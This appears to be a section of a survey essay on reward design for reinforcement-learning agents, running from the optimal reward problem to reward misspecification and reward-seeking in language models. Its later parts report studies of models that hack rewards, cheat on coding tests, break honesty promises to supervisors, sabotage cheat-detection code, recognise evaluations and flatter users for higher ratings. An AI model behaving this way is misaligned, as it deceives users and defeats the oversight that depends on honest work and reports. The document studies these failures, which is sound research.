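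Using a shared network instead of individual ones changes the objective as well as the reward. Selection then favours whatever helps the group, and no player can gain an advantage over others in the same episode by having a more selfish reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence that evolution can find rewards for a designer who wants the whole group to do well and controls every member's reward. It gives no reason for a selfish designer to make a single agent kind to strangers, and the networks selected by individual scores suggest that such a designer should not.

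The agents also knew exactly how many points the others were earning, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They suggest giving agents noisier signals instead, such as the equivalent of a smile or a frown, and studying what happens when agents can deceive each other. Even an agent that knows the others' exact scores can't tell from them what the others want. It could see that a neighbour was collecting few apples, but not whether the neighbour was holding back for the group's sake or was just bad at finding them.

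## Whether the best reward becomes the designer's objective as agents grow more capable

In the single-agent experiments, a reward that differed from the designer's objective helped by making up for something the agent could not do. In the limit of increasing capability, almost by definition, no other reward does better than the objective itself, so designers can simply reward agents for what they want. But the gain from using a different reward does not always shrink steadily as agents improve, and not every optimal reward comes to agree with the objective.

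### The argument from the limit

Sorg and colleagues offered the following argument as a conjecture in 2010, and Sorg asserted it in his dissertation a year later. As computers improve, the designer can choose from more agents. In the limit, the designer can choose from every possible rule for turning a history into an action. A designer who keeps the objective as the reward can then pick the best of these rules, so a different reward cannot improve the result.

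The reward does no work in this reasoning. The unlimited set includes a chess program that plays perfectly whatever reward it receives, even a reward for losing. The argument amounts to saying that a designer who can have any behaviour at all doesn't need a particular reward to obtain it. (The 2010 paper actually prints the conjecture about a different pair of agents, one bounded and one unbounded, each with its best reward. The reason it gives fits only unbounded agents, and the dissertation compares those.)

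For an agent that falls short of the limit, the same reasoning gives a ceiling:

gain from the best reward ≤ best possible score − score with the objective reward

If a chess program rewarded for winning wins 95 per cent of its games, and perfect play would win 98 per cent, no other reward can add more than three percentage points. A faster computer reduces this maximum gain if it makes the program win more often. The argument doesn't establish how much more often the program would win, so it doesn't establish how quickly the objective becomes good enough to use as the reward.

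The improvement also has to remove the limit that is hurting the agent's performance. The planner that could not see its food already had unlimited planning depth, yet with the objective reward it ate less often than an agent that moved at random.

### Gains that rise before they fall

The weakest agents have the most room to improve, but they may be unable to use a better reward. In the five-cell corridor, the agent was furthest from the ideal at planning depth 0, but the added reward didn't help it there and helped most at depth 1.

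The gain also peaked at middle depths on Sorg and colleagues' three-by-three grid, and they suggest that other limits will show the same pattern. A gain that is zero at both ends and positive in between must rise before it falls, so a designer who upgrades a very weak agent may find that the choice of reward matters more than before.

More time to learn can have the same effect, depending on the designer's objective. In Fish-or-Bait, the optimal reward's lead was small at short lifetimes and grew to a roughly constant 450 points at long ones. A designer who cares about total food would still see the full difference, but the average difference per step would shrink toward zero as lifetimes grew. It was 0.009 over 50,000 steps, the longest lifetime tested, and would be 0.00045 over a million.

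### Many rewards with the same best policy

Because the chess program plays perfectly whatever its reward, every reward is optimal for it, including a reward for losing. An optimal reward therefore need not agree with the designer's objective.

Fewer rewards work for a program that maximises its reward, but the designer still has many to choose from. Potential-based shaping gives infinitely many rewards with the same optimal policies. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) analyses another case, from the training of language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The objective is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The agent's reward is the objective multiplied by γᴷ, where K is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the reasoning.

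Suppose a model has three ways to tackle a problem:

| Method | Chance of being correct | Reasoning tokens | Expected reward, γ = 1 | γ = 0.9995 | γ = 0.998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambling | 100% | 400 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Careful | 100% | 200 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Hasty | 90% | 100 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

With γ = 1, the agent's reward is the designer's objective, and the rambling and careful methods tie for best. With γ = 0.9995, the careful method alone scores highest, and it is still one of the best under the objective. With γ = 0.998, the penalty for length is too strong, and the hasty method scores highest.

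Ayoub and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the model has a finite set of policies. If γ is close enough to 1, the expected reward is approximately

p × [1 − (1 − γ)K]

where p is the chance of a correct answer and K is now the average amount of reasoning in correct answers. As γ approaches 1, the second factor approaches 1, so p decides between policies and K only breaks ties. Every γ between some threshold and 1 therefore leads a perfect maximiser to the highest possible accuracy, although none of these rewards equals the objective.

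If an agent maximises its reward perfectly, the optimal reward must lead it to a policy that is also best by the designer's objective, even if the reward and the objective differ. This rules out rewards like the one that worked best in Acrobot, which suits only a limited learner.

### What the argument takes for granted

The limit argument concerns a single agent. When rivals react to each other's rewards, as the two firms did to each other's contracts, a designer can do better by giving even a perfect maximiser a reward that differs from the designer's own objective. Sorg left the case of several agents to future work and expected game theory to govern it.

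Sorg also assumes that designers know their own preferences. If the score leaves something out, the argument still applies to the score as written, and a stronger agent may get better at exploiting the omission. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies agents that maximise a proxy, a reward that correlates with the true objective but does not match it. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The paper found that this happened with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of rewards.

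Finally, "more capable" here means better at finding a high-scoring policy in the environment where the designer scores the agent, not at coping with new environments. In the corridor, new food always appears at the far end, so walking back and forth and walking towards the food both produce a meal every four steps. The two policies therefore score the same on the designer's objective, however well the agent optimises. If the food later stays in one place, an agent that walks back and forth wastes half its trips.

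### A bonus that stays fixed while the agent improves

The bonus for capturing the queen may help a weak chess program, but not a perfect one. If the designer keeps the bonus as the program improves, it will at some point stop helping and start to make the program play worse. The designer may not be able to tell this from the program's reward, because a better program collects more reward.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) kept the reward fixed and changed the agent. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of road traffic, a COVID-19 response and insulin dosing, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They made the agents' neural networks up to 10,000 times larger, and in some tests varied the training time, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations. Performance on the true objective fell under five of the nine rewards,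 suddenly in four of those cases.

One of the traffic rewards used average speed in place of short journey times. Agents with small networks let a car merge from a ramp, which slightly slowed the other traffic. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, because this raised the average speed. Suppose twenty cars would all drive at 90 km/h if the car merged, but the other nineteen could drive at 100 if it stayed on the ramp and never arrived. The average speed is 90 in the first case and 95 in the second.

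A flawed reward doesn't always have this effect. In Riverraid, a reward for staying alive while shooting as little as possible also raised the game score, because agents that flew better survived longer and earned points at checkpoints.

Pan and colleagues designed these rewards to be flawed, so their counts don't show how often a useful bonus turns harmful. Their test of training time comes closest to that question. With a Riverraid reward that gave too little weight to smooth flying, the true score at first rose along with the reward, then fell as training went on. In another test, finer control of the cars lowered the true score while the agent's reward stayed roughly constant, so a designer who watched only that reward would have missed the decline.

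Recent results with language models differ on the direction of the effect. Reward hacking occurs when an agent raises its reward in ways that defeat the designer's purpose. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports how often this happened in models that answer safety questions about images. Under one fixed reward, the hacking rate fell from 42.6 per cent for a model with 2 billion parameters to 19.1 per cent with 8 billion, but only to 18.3 per cent with 32 billion. According to the paper, the reward still encouraged the wrong behaviour at the largest size. With a better reward, the rate at 32 billion parameters was 11.9 per cent.

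*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold more like those of Pan and colleagues. In its test environment, models visibly hacked the reward only once they were large enough that probing showed they could predict what the evaluator would accept. Models from three families, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, ended training with hack rates of 0.45 to 0.50.

These results may be compatible, since a larger model is better both at finding loopholes and at doing the task honestly, and which ability matters more could depend on the task. Better training methods may not solve the problem either. In the small grid worlds used in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), training reliably raised the visible reward but did not improve a hidden safety score, and sometimes lowered it.

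A designer can avoid the problem by letting the bonus fade, as count-based exploration bonuses do, or by choosing the reward again whenever the agent changes. Either way, the designer needs the objective score to tell whether the bonus still helps. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy reward accompanies real quality early in training, so early success is poor evidence that a reward is safe to keep.

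### Training a reasoning model on correct answers

Reasoning models are a useful case because they are far more capable than a planner on a grid, and a program can check their answers to many problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a general language model without first showing it worked examples. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program scored them. The training algorithm subtracted the group's average from each score, divided the result by the group's standard deviation, and made answers with above-average scores more likely. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

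A reward for correct answers alone can be useless to a weak model but adequate for a stronger one, because if all 16 answers to a question are wrong, none stands out and the model learns nothing about correctness. If a model answers each question correctly 15.6 per cent of the time, at least one of its 16 answers will be right for 93 per cent of questions. If it succeeds one time in a thousand, this falls to 1.6 per cent. Both figures are lower in practice because real questions vary in difficulty.

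Even R1-Zero's reward included more than the objective. DeepSeek added an equally weighted format reward for placing the reasoning between the right markers. Ayoub and colleagues classify such a reward as intrinsic. In their view, the correctness reward is enough for a model to learn an optimal policy, but a format reward can guide it there.

DeepSeek chose not to use process rewards, which come from a neural network that judges the individual steps of the reasoning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists among DeepSeek's reasons the difficulty of defining a step and judging whether it is correct. DeepSeek had also found that models learn to exploit neural reward models during long training and that retraining the reward models is expensive, so it also avoided networks that judge final answers on reasoning tasks. The decision is therefore evidence that the available process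 rewards were unsafe to optimise hard, but a capable model might still benefit from a reliable one.

### Adding rewards for readability and helpfulness

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For the full model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, so on an English question, reasoning with 900 English words out of 1,000 earned 0.9. DeepSeek trained the model with and without this reward and found that it slightly lowered performance, but kept it because people prefer readable reasoning.

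DeepSeek wanted readability as well as accuracy, so the extra reward expressed part of its objective and moved R1's reward closer to it. If accuracy were the whole objective, the extra reward would have moved R1's reward away from it, and this result would be a small piece of evidence for rewarding accuracy alone.

The same is true of the preference rewards that DeepSeek used to train R1. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used neural networks to reward helpfulness and harmlessness only in the final 400. It found that using these rewards for longer could lead to reward hacking. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) argues that they are feasible only once the model's reasoning is solid. An exploration bonus fades as the agent improves, but DeepSeek added these rewards when the model was already at its most capable.

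| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the last stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, mathematics | 88.1 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 75.8 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard, open-ended requests | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero did better than R1 on two of the three tests with checkable answers and much worse on the others. The rewards may not explain this, because DeepSeek also trained R1 on about 800,000 worked examples. The last two columns come closer to isolating the final stage, where accuracy barely changed and the ArenaHard score rose by 17 points. Part of that rise may come from the reward's similarity to the test, since DeepSeek used ArenaHard's prompt format to collect the judgments that trained its helpfulness reward.

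For tasks such as writing, which no rule can check, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. It considers longer training on such tasks an open problem.

### Comparing rewards at the same accuracy

Ayoub and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training four language models with and without the discount on reasoning tokens while keeping the format reward the same. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 correctly answered 91.06 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems without the discount and 91.07 per cent with it, and the discount shortened its responses by 22 per cent. Discounting the whole response instead of just the reasoning lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, partly because the model sometimes left out the required markers.

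The accuracies are equal partly because of how the researchers chose the discount. They reported the setting with the shortest responses among those that at least matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. They also gave the discounted models more attempts where needed, so that both kinds of model trained on similar amounts of text.

Some of the larger models also became more accurate. Phi-4's score rose from 51 to 61 per cent on AMC 2023 and from 14 to 19.3 per cent on AIME 2025, but fell from 36.9 to 35.7 per cent on a set of olympiad problems. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain there is between one and two more correct answers. If the gains are real, a reward other than accuracy produced higher accuracy, as the optimal reward problem allows. But a designer who pays for every token wants shorter responses for their own sake, so a reward for brevity is part of that designer's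 objective.

Comparing two or three rewards can show that one of them beats the objective, but not that no possible reward does. R1-Zero's success shows that rewarding correct answers, with some reward for format, can work very well, but not whether another reward would have worked better.

To measure how the gain changes with capability, researchers would have to fix the objective, train models of increasing size from one family, and search for the best reward at each size. Sorg and colleagues did this with planning depth instead of model size, on a grid with nine cells. DeepSeek started from a single base model. Ayoub and colleagues' two larger models gained more accuracy from the discount than their two smaller ones, which is the opposite of a steady decline, but the two pairs were also trained on different problems and evaluated on different tests. Testing five model sizes, with the 400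 training runs that Eureka used for each task, would take 2,000 runs, which is feasible for small simulated robots but far too expensive for a model like R1.

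## What a reward function says about the designer's goal and the trained agent's goal

DeepSeek weighted R1-Zero's reward for correct answers the same as its reward for placing its reasoning between the right markers. The equal weights don't show that DeepSeek cared as much about the markers as about correct answers, or that the trained model does. The first depends on why DeepSeek chose the reward, and the second on what training did to the model.

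### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward received over time. If this is true, a designer can write any goal as a reward function. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives the conditions that the designer's preferences must meet for this to be possible.

It begins with preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories. Four standard axioms apply to them. A person can compare any two gambles, never prefers in a circle, doesn't change a preference when both options are mixed with the same third one, and has a break-even point between a better and a worse option. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences satisfy these axioms acts as if maximising the average of a utility u, which assigns one number to each whole history. A fifth axiom allows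 the utility to be split into rewards for single steps:

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Here t is the first step, h is everything after it, r(t) is the reward for the first step, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. The first step can shrink the differences between the histories that might follow, but it can't reverse them.

Some sensible goals break this rule. Suppose a robot watchman checks one wing of a building in the evening and one at midnight, and the designer wants it to check both the east and west wings. The better choice at midnight is whichever wing the robot didn't check in the evening. A reward that depends only on the current visit can't always favour the unchecked wing. The designer can fix this by letting the reward also depend on which wing the robot checked earlier.

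Limits on averages are harder to express as rewards. Suppose a designer wants a delivery van to make as many deliveries as possible, provided its expected fuel use is at most 10 litres. Plan A makes 5 deliveries with 10 litres, and plan B makes 8 with 12 litres, so the designer must choose A. Now suppose a coin toss determines whether the van goes out. Plan A then averages 2.5 deliveries and 5 litres, and plan B averages 4 deliveries and 6 litres. Both are within the limit, so the designer chooses B. No reward function produces both choices, because the coin toss halves the difference between the plans' expected rewards without changing which is higher.

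*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* distinguishes subjective goals, where the agent can work out the reward from its own observations, from objective goals, where a designer holds the preferences and sends the agent a reward. Sutton's statement of the reward hypothesis doesn't make this distinction. If the designer's preferences satisfy the paper's axioms, some reward function ranks policies exactly as the designer does.

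That reward function can serve as the objective reward in the optimal reward problem. But a correct ranking of policies doesn't determine which policy a particular agent will reach when it learns from that reward. The reward hypothesis can therefore be true of the designer's goal in Fish-or-Bait, even though the best reward for some lifetimes reverses the designer's ranking. The optimal reward problem also requires less than the reward hypothesis does. It needs only a score for whole histories, so the watchman's designer can count the nights on which the robot checked both wings. But the optimal reward problem can't accommodate the van's fuel limit, because it also ranks agents by their average score.

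### Rewards that name a goal and rewards that dictate the moves

A planner can work with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. This reward leaves the route open, so any policy could be the best one, depending on the environment. The same planner can also work with Sorg's reward of 0 for each prescribed action and −1 for any other, which makes the same policy best in every environment.

Rewards can also dictate random behaviour. Sorg proved that, with the right reward, a suitable planner will follow even a policy that mixes its actions in fixed proportions. The planner has to choose its first action with probability proportional to e^(τQ), as the planner in PGRD does. One reward that works is

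R(s, a) = (1/τ) ln [ π(a | s) / π(a* | s) ]

where π(a | s) is the probability the designer wants for action a in state s, and a* is the action the designer wants most often there. The reward for a* is always 0 and no other reward is higher, so the best continuation from any state is worth 0. Looking further ahead then adds nothing to the planned return, however the environment works. For example, suppose τ = 1 and the designer wants the agent to go left 80 per cent of the time and right 20 per cent. The reward for left is 0 and the reward for right is ln 0.25, or about −1.39. The planner goes left with probability 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. (An action that the policy never takes would need an infinite penalty, but a large one comes close enough.)

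A designer can produce any behaviour with a suitable reward, so the fact that an agent maximises a reward implies nothing about the designer's goal. A designer who rewards a chess program for making a specified move in each position might want it to win, or to lose in a way that teaches a child. To infer the goal, an observer needs to know how the designer chose the reward.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

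Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this into a calculation, which they call inverse reward design. The designer has a true objective, which the agent can't see, and writes a proxy reward with a particular training environment in mind. The agent assumes that the designer chose the proxy with probability

P(proxy | true objective) ∝ exp( β × E[ true score of the behaviour the proxy produces in training ] )

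The number β measures the designer's skill. If β is 0, the designer picks a proxy at random. If β is large, the designer almost always picks the proxy that produces the best behaviour in the training environment, and that proxy is the solution to the optimal reward problem. The formula describes a designer who solves this problem imperfectly, and the agent infers the designer's objective from the chosen proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the problem from Singh and colleagues, but treat the designer, rather than the agent, as limited.

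In an invented example, a robot can reach its target over dirt or by a shorter route over grass. A designer who dislikes grass values the dirt route at 4 and the grass route at 2, while one who doesn't mind grass values them at 4 and 6. The proxy penalises grass, so the robot takes the dirt route in training. With β = 1, the first designer would choose this proxy over one that ignores grass with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e²), or 0.88, and the second would choose it with probability 0.12. If the robot initially thought both kinds of designer equally likely, it should now be 88 per cent sure that its designer dislikes grass.

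Suppose the robot meets lava, which the training environment didn't contain. The proxy gives lava a weight of zero, but a proxy with a large penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training. The zero is therefore no evidence that lava is safe, and the robot's beliefs about lava should stay as they were before it saw the proxy.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps also had 5 per cent lava. The robot drew a sample of objectives that fitted the proxy and planned for the worst of them at each step. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the proxy literally. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each cell. It still avoided the lava well when the designer had defined the proxy directly on those numbers. It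 did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that could label cells only as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to infer the objective from behaviour that depended on the classifier's labels, and a weighted sum of the 50 numbers that explained this behaviour was harder to find.

The same caution kept the robot from exploiting a proxy. In another test, two sensors detected the same targets in training, but on the test maps some cells registered as targets on only one sensor. The cautious robot went to the targets that both sensors detected.

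The researchers acknowledge that planning for the worst also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The method also needs a list of candidate objectives that includes something close to the true one, and in these experiments every candidate was a weighted sum of the features. The Lavaland experiments support the basic idea that the weight on something absent from training carries no information about the designer's goal, but a designer of a real robot would still have to decide which objectives to consider.

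### Misreading the reward of a limited agent

Inverse reward design needs a model of the agent as well as of the designer, because the observer must work out what behavior each proxy reward would have produced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a near-optimal agent. An observer who assumes this about a bounded agent can draw the wrong conclusion about the designer's goal from a well-chosen reward.

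In Fish-or-Bait with a lifetime of 20,000 steps, the best reward strongly favours eating worms and penalises catching fish. Read literally, this reward implies that the designer wants the agent to avoid catching fish. Someone using inverse reward design would instead compare eating worms with the designer's alternatives. Eating worms earns the designer about 800 points, while an agent that fished perfectly from the start would earn about 1,480, at the rough rate of 0.074 points a step estimated earlier. If they assumed that the designer expected such an agent, they would infer that a fish is worth less than about 0.54, because a skilled designer would otherwise have rewarded fishing, but the designer actually values a fish at 1.

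The real agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, which leaves 8,000 for fishing and earns only about 590 points. An observer who knows this can see that the reward makes sense for a designer who values a fish at 1. But it also makes sense for any other value up to about 1.35, so even an observer who interprets the reward correctly can only narrow the designer's goal to a range.

The error comes from the assumed agent model, since the definition of inverse reward design accepts any model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intended to try agents that plan only approximately. But few designers record how their agent learned, how long it had and what it could perceive. Without those details, an observer may mistake a reward term that compensates for the agent's limits for part of the designer's goal. The mistake would matter most if someone gave the inferred goal to a better agent, which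 would then avoid fish although it could catch them easily.

### The argument that reward is not what agents pursue

A planner uses its reward function every time it acts, and a Q-learner chooses actions using its predictions of reward. But many modern agents consist of a policy network that training adjusts directly. After training ends, the network keeps choosing actions without receiving any reward. The essay *two notions of a goal* points out that such an agent stops learning while it continues to act, whereas people do both at once all their lives.

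Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that agents trained by reinforcement learning will not generally aim at reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. In a note added in 2023, he limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without planning through a model of the environment.

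In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a bin. Pressing the button changes the robot's network so that similar actions become more likely in similar situations. In the simplest update rule, the reward only multiplies the size of the change, and the robot need not perceive the reward.

Training builds on whatever produced the action. While the robot was putting trash away, its network was presumably processing trash, bins and arm movements, so training strengthens the connections involved in that processing. It would strengthen an aim of getting reward only if that aim had already helped produce the action. Turner sees no more reason to expect such an aim in an untrained robot than to expect a robot trained in a blue room to start pursuing blue walls.

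The robot may later learn what the button does. Turner argues that by then its goal is already to put trash in bins, and that it would avoid pressing the button because it can predict that doing so would train it to press buttons instead. He thinks most people who know about addictive drugs avoid them for the same reason.

Proofs that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward don't change his view, because they assume that the agent tries every action often enough. A real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. He also rejects the argument that, because training selects for high reward, it must produce reward optimisers. Training selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanied the reward, such as trash ending up in bins. Evolution also selected for fitness without producing people who want fitness above all.

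Turner concludes that designers should treat reward as a schedule for building useful habits into an agent, and stop looking for an objective that would be safe to maximise. This view fits the agent reward in the optimal reward problem well. The penalty for catching fish was a way to keep a slow learner eating worms, and it didn't depend on anyone believing that fish were bad. But a designer who takes Turner's advice still needs an objective to judge whether the habits are useful.

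### Where the argument is weakest

Training selects equally for reward and for the task only if reward always matches success at the task. Suppose a coding model gets reward for passing tests, and in 5 tasks out of 100 the tests reject every correct solution but accept a trick. A model that always solves the problem as asked passes 95 tasks, while one that does whatever passes the tests can pass all 100, so training favours the second model once it tries the tricks. Flawed tests are common, so this is probably the usual case. Still, a model whose goal is to pass tests may not have the goal of increasing the reward number itself, or of pressing a button that increases it.

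The argument about timing suits a robot that starts with no prior training. A language model's pretraining text usually includes material about reinforcement learning, reward and graders, so thoughts about what a grader will accept can help produce its first answers when training with rewards begins. That training can then strengthen those thoughts. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed pretrained models.

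He also didn't claim that reward-seeking was impossible. Some people care a great deal about reward for its own sake, and he expected capable agents to have weaker desires of this kind. The disagreement is about how strong those desires become, and experiments can help settle it.

A model that cheats on its tests by writing the expected answers into its code may be thinking about the grader, or it may have picked up a habit that used to be rewarded. Finding out which is true requires changing what the model believes about the grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes too.

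### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran this test at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one way of writing code and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then writes code the way the grader in its documents rewards, the model is responding to its beliefs about the grader.

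The grader's and user's preferences must conflict. In early trials, the researchers described only one party's preferences, and the models assumed that everyone else agreed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

In a check on short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each of three models had been trained to please: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It was then applied to snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model followed the grader more as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. Its choices between the other parties changed comparatively little.

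In the most striking test, the model had promised to be honest with a supervisor but could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Snapshot of the model | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The early model's odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and the late model's were nearly 70 times as high. However, the late model had broken the promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the documents made it honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, rather than teaching it to break promises. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents also made honesty more prominent in general.

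They also compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with versions of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in those trained to cheat.

These results count against the idea that trained models simply keep the habits that reward once strengthened. The late o3 snapshot acted on facts about the grader that it had learned only from documents. But the promise test doesn't quite match Turner's definition, because the model that followed the grader also completed the task, so it never had to choose reward over completion. A few transcripts come closer to the definition. In one, a user asked for an odd number, but the model gave an even one after seeing data indicating that the grader rewarded even numbers. The researchers picked these transcripts as illustrations, so they don't show how common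 such choices are.

Their definition also covers a model that pleases the grader for some other purpose, such as avoiding further training. All of it concerns graders' preferences, mostly in coding, where labs train models heavily. A model could follow graders' preferences in coding and ignore them in ordinary conversation.

Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was representing a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation therefore helped the model earn reward, although this doesn't establish that reward was the model's main aim.

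### What else a model learns from cheating

Training a model on a reward it can exploit may also give it aims that have little to do with the reward. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. GPT-4o became substantially more deceptive on all three tests of deception, and o3-mini did on all but the test of making up facts. Yet both scored 0 per cent on the paper's main measure of misaligned behaviour, which was built to detect broader problems.

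MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in situations where cheating earned no reward. They had given the model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to such cheating. When they asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

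They also tried a remedy called inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in its training instructions that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheats and gets the reward, but it misbehaves less elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues note that the remedy works only partly. Even a partial effect bears on what a reward implies about an agent's goals, because the models came out different with and without the instructions, although the reward and the rewarded behaviour were the same. An observer who knew the reward function and each model's score could not have told which model would sabotage its work.

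### Rewards that adapt to the user

The optimal reward problem takes the designer's objective as given, but most objectives that a program can compute leave out part of what the designer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* uses the term "objective compression" for this loss, which occurs when reward models and automatic checkers reduce human values to a few numbers that an agent can exploit.

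David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose letting users correct the reward as the agent learns. If a user asked for help getting fitter, a neural network would turn measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps walked into a reward, and the user's reported satisfaction would adjust the network over time. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and measurements from the world as the signal the agent learns from. If people became alarmed at what an agent was doing, their concern would change the reward before the harm went far.

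In the optimal reward problem, user feedback is the objective reward and the network's output is the agent reward. The proposal improves on a fixed reward because a user can complain on noticing that the agent counts steps but ignores a sore knee. But the search still favours whatever raises the feedback. Suppose one agent reward leads the agent to improve the user's health by 8 units and earn a satisfaction rating of 6. Another leads it to improve health by 2 units but send flattering reports, which earn a rating of 9. The search selects the second reward, and the guarantee of the optimal reward problem still holds, because no other candidate produces more satisfaction.

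Steven Byrnes (2025) objected that the proposal does not solve the problem of controlling such agents. A capable agent could get better feedback by deceiving or pressuring its users, and if it expected them to change its reward when concerned, it could hide the signs that would concern them. His criticism assumes that the agent plans ahead to protect its reward, which Turner disputes. But the outer loop would select the flattering agent even if it had no such plan and had never represented the user's rating, so adapting the reward is risky on either view of what agents pursue.

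Feedback works best where users can check the result. Someone learning Spanish from an agent soon finds out whether Spanish speakers understand her, but someone who relies on an agent for medical or financial advice may not discover a mistake for years. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the agent treat what people tell it as evidence and ask when it is unsure. This would help an agent whose goal is to learn the answer, but it would help less if the agent had learned which questions get a favorable reply.

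Testing the finished agent more carefully may not reveal the difference. A model that does whatever it believes the grader rewards will tend to do well in any evaluation it recognises, because an evaluation also has a grader. In some trials where Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference openly, models identified the set-up as a test and sided with the user, in one case writing that graders would reward this. A designer who uses such tests to compare candidate rewards could choose the reward that trained the agent to recognise tests.
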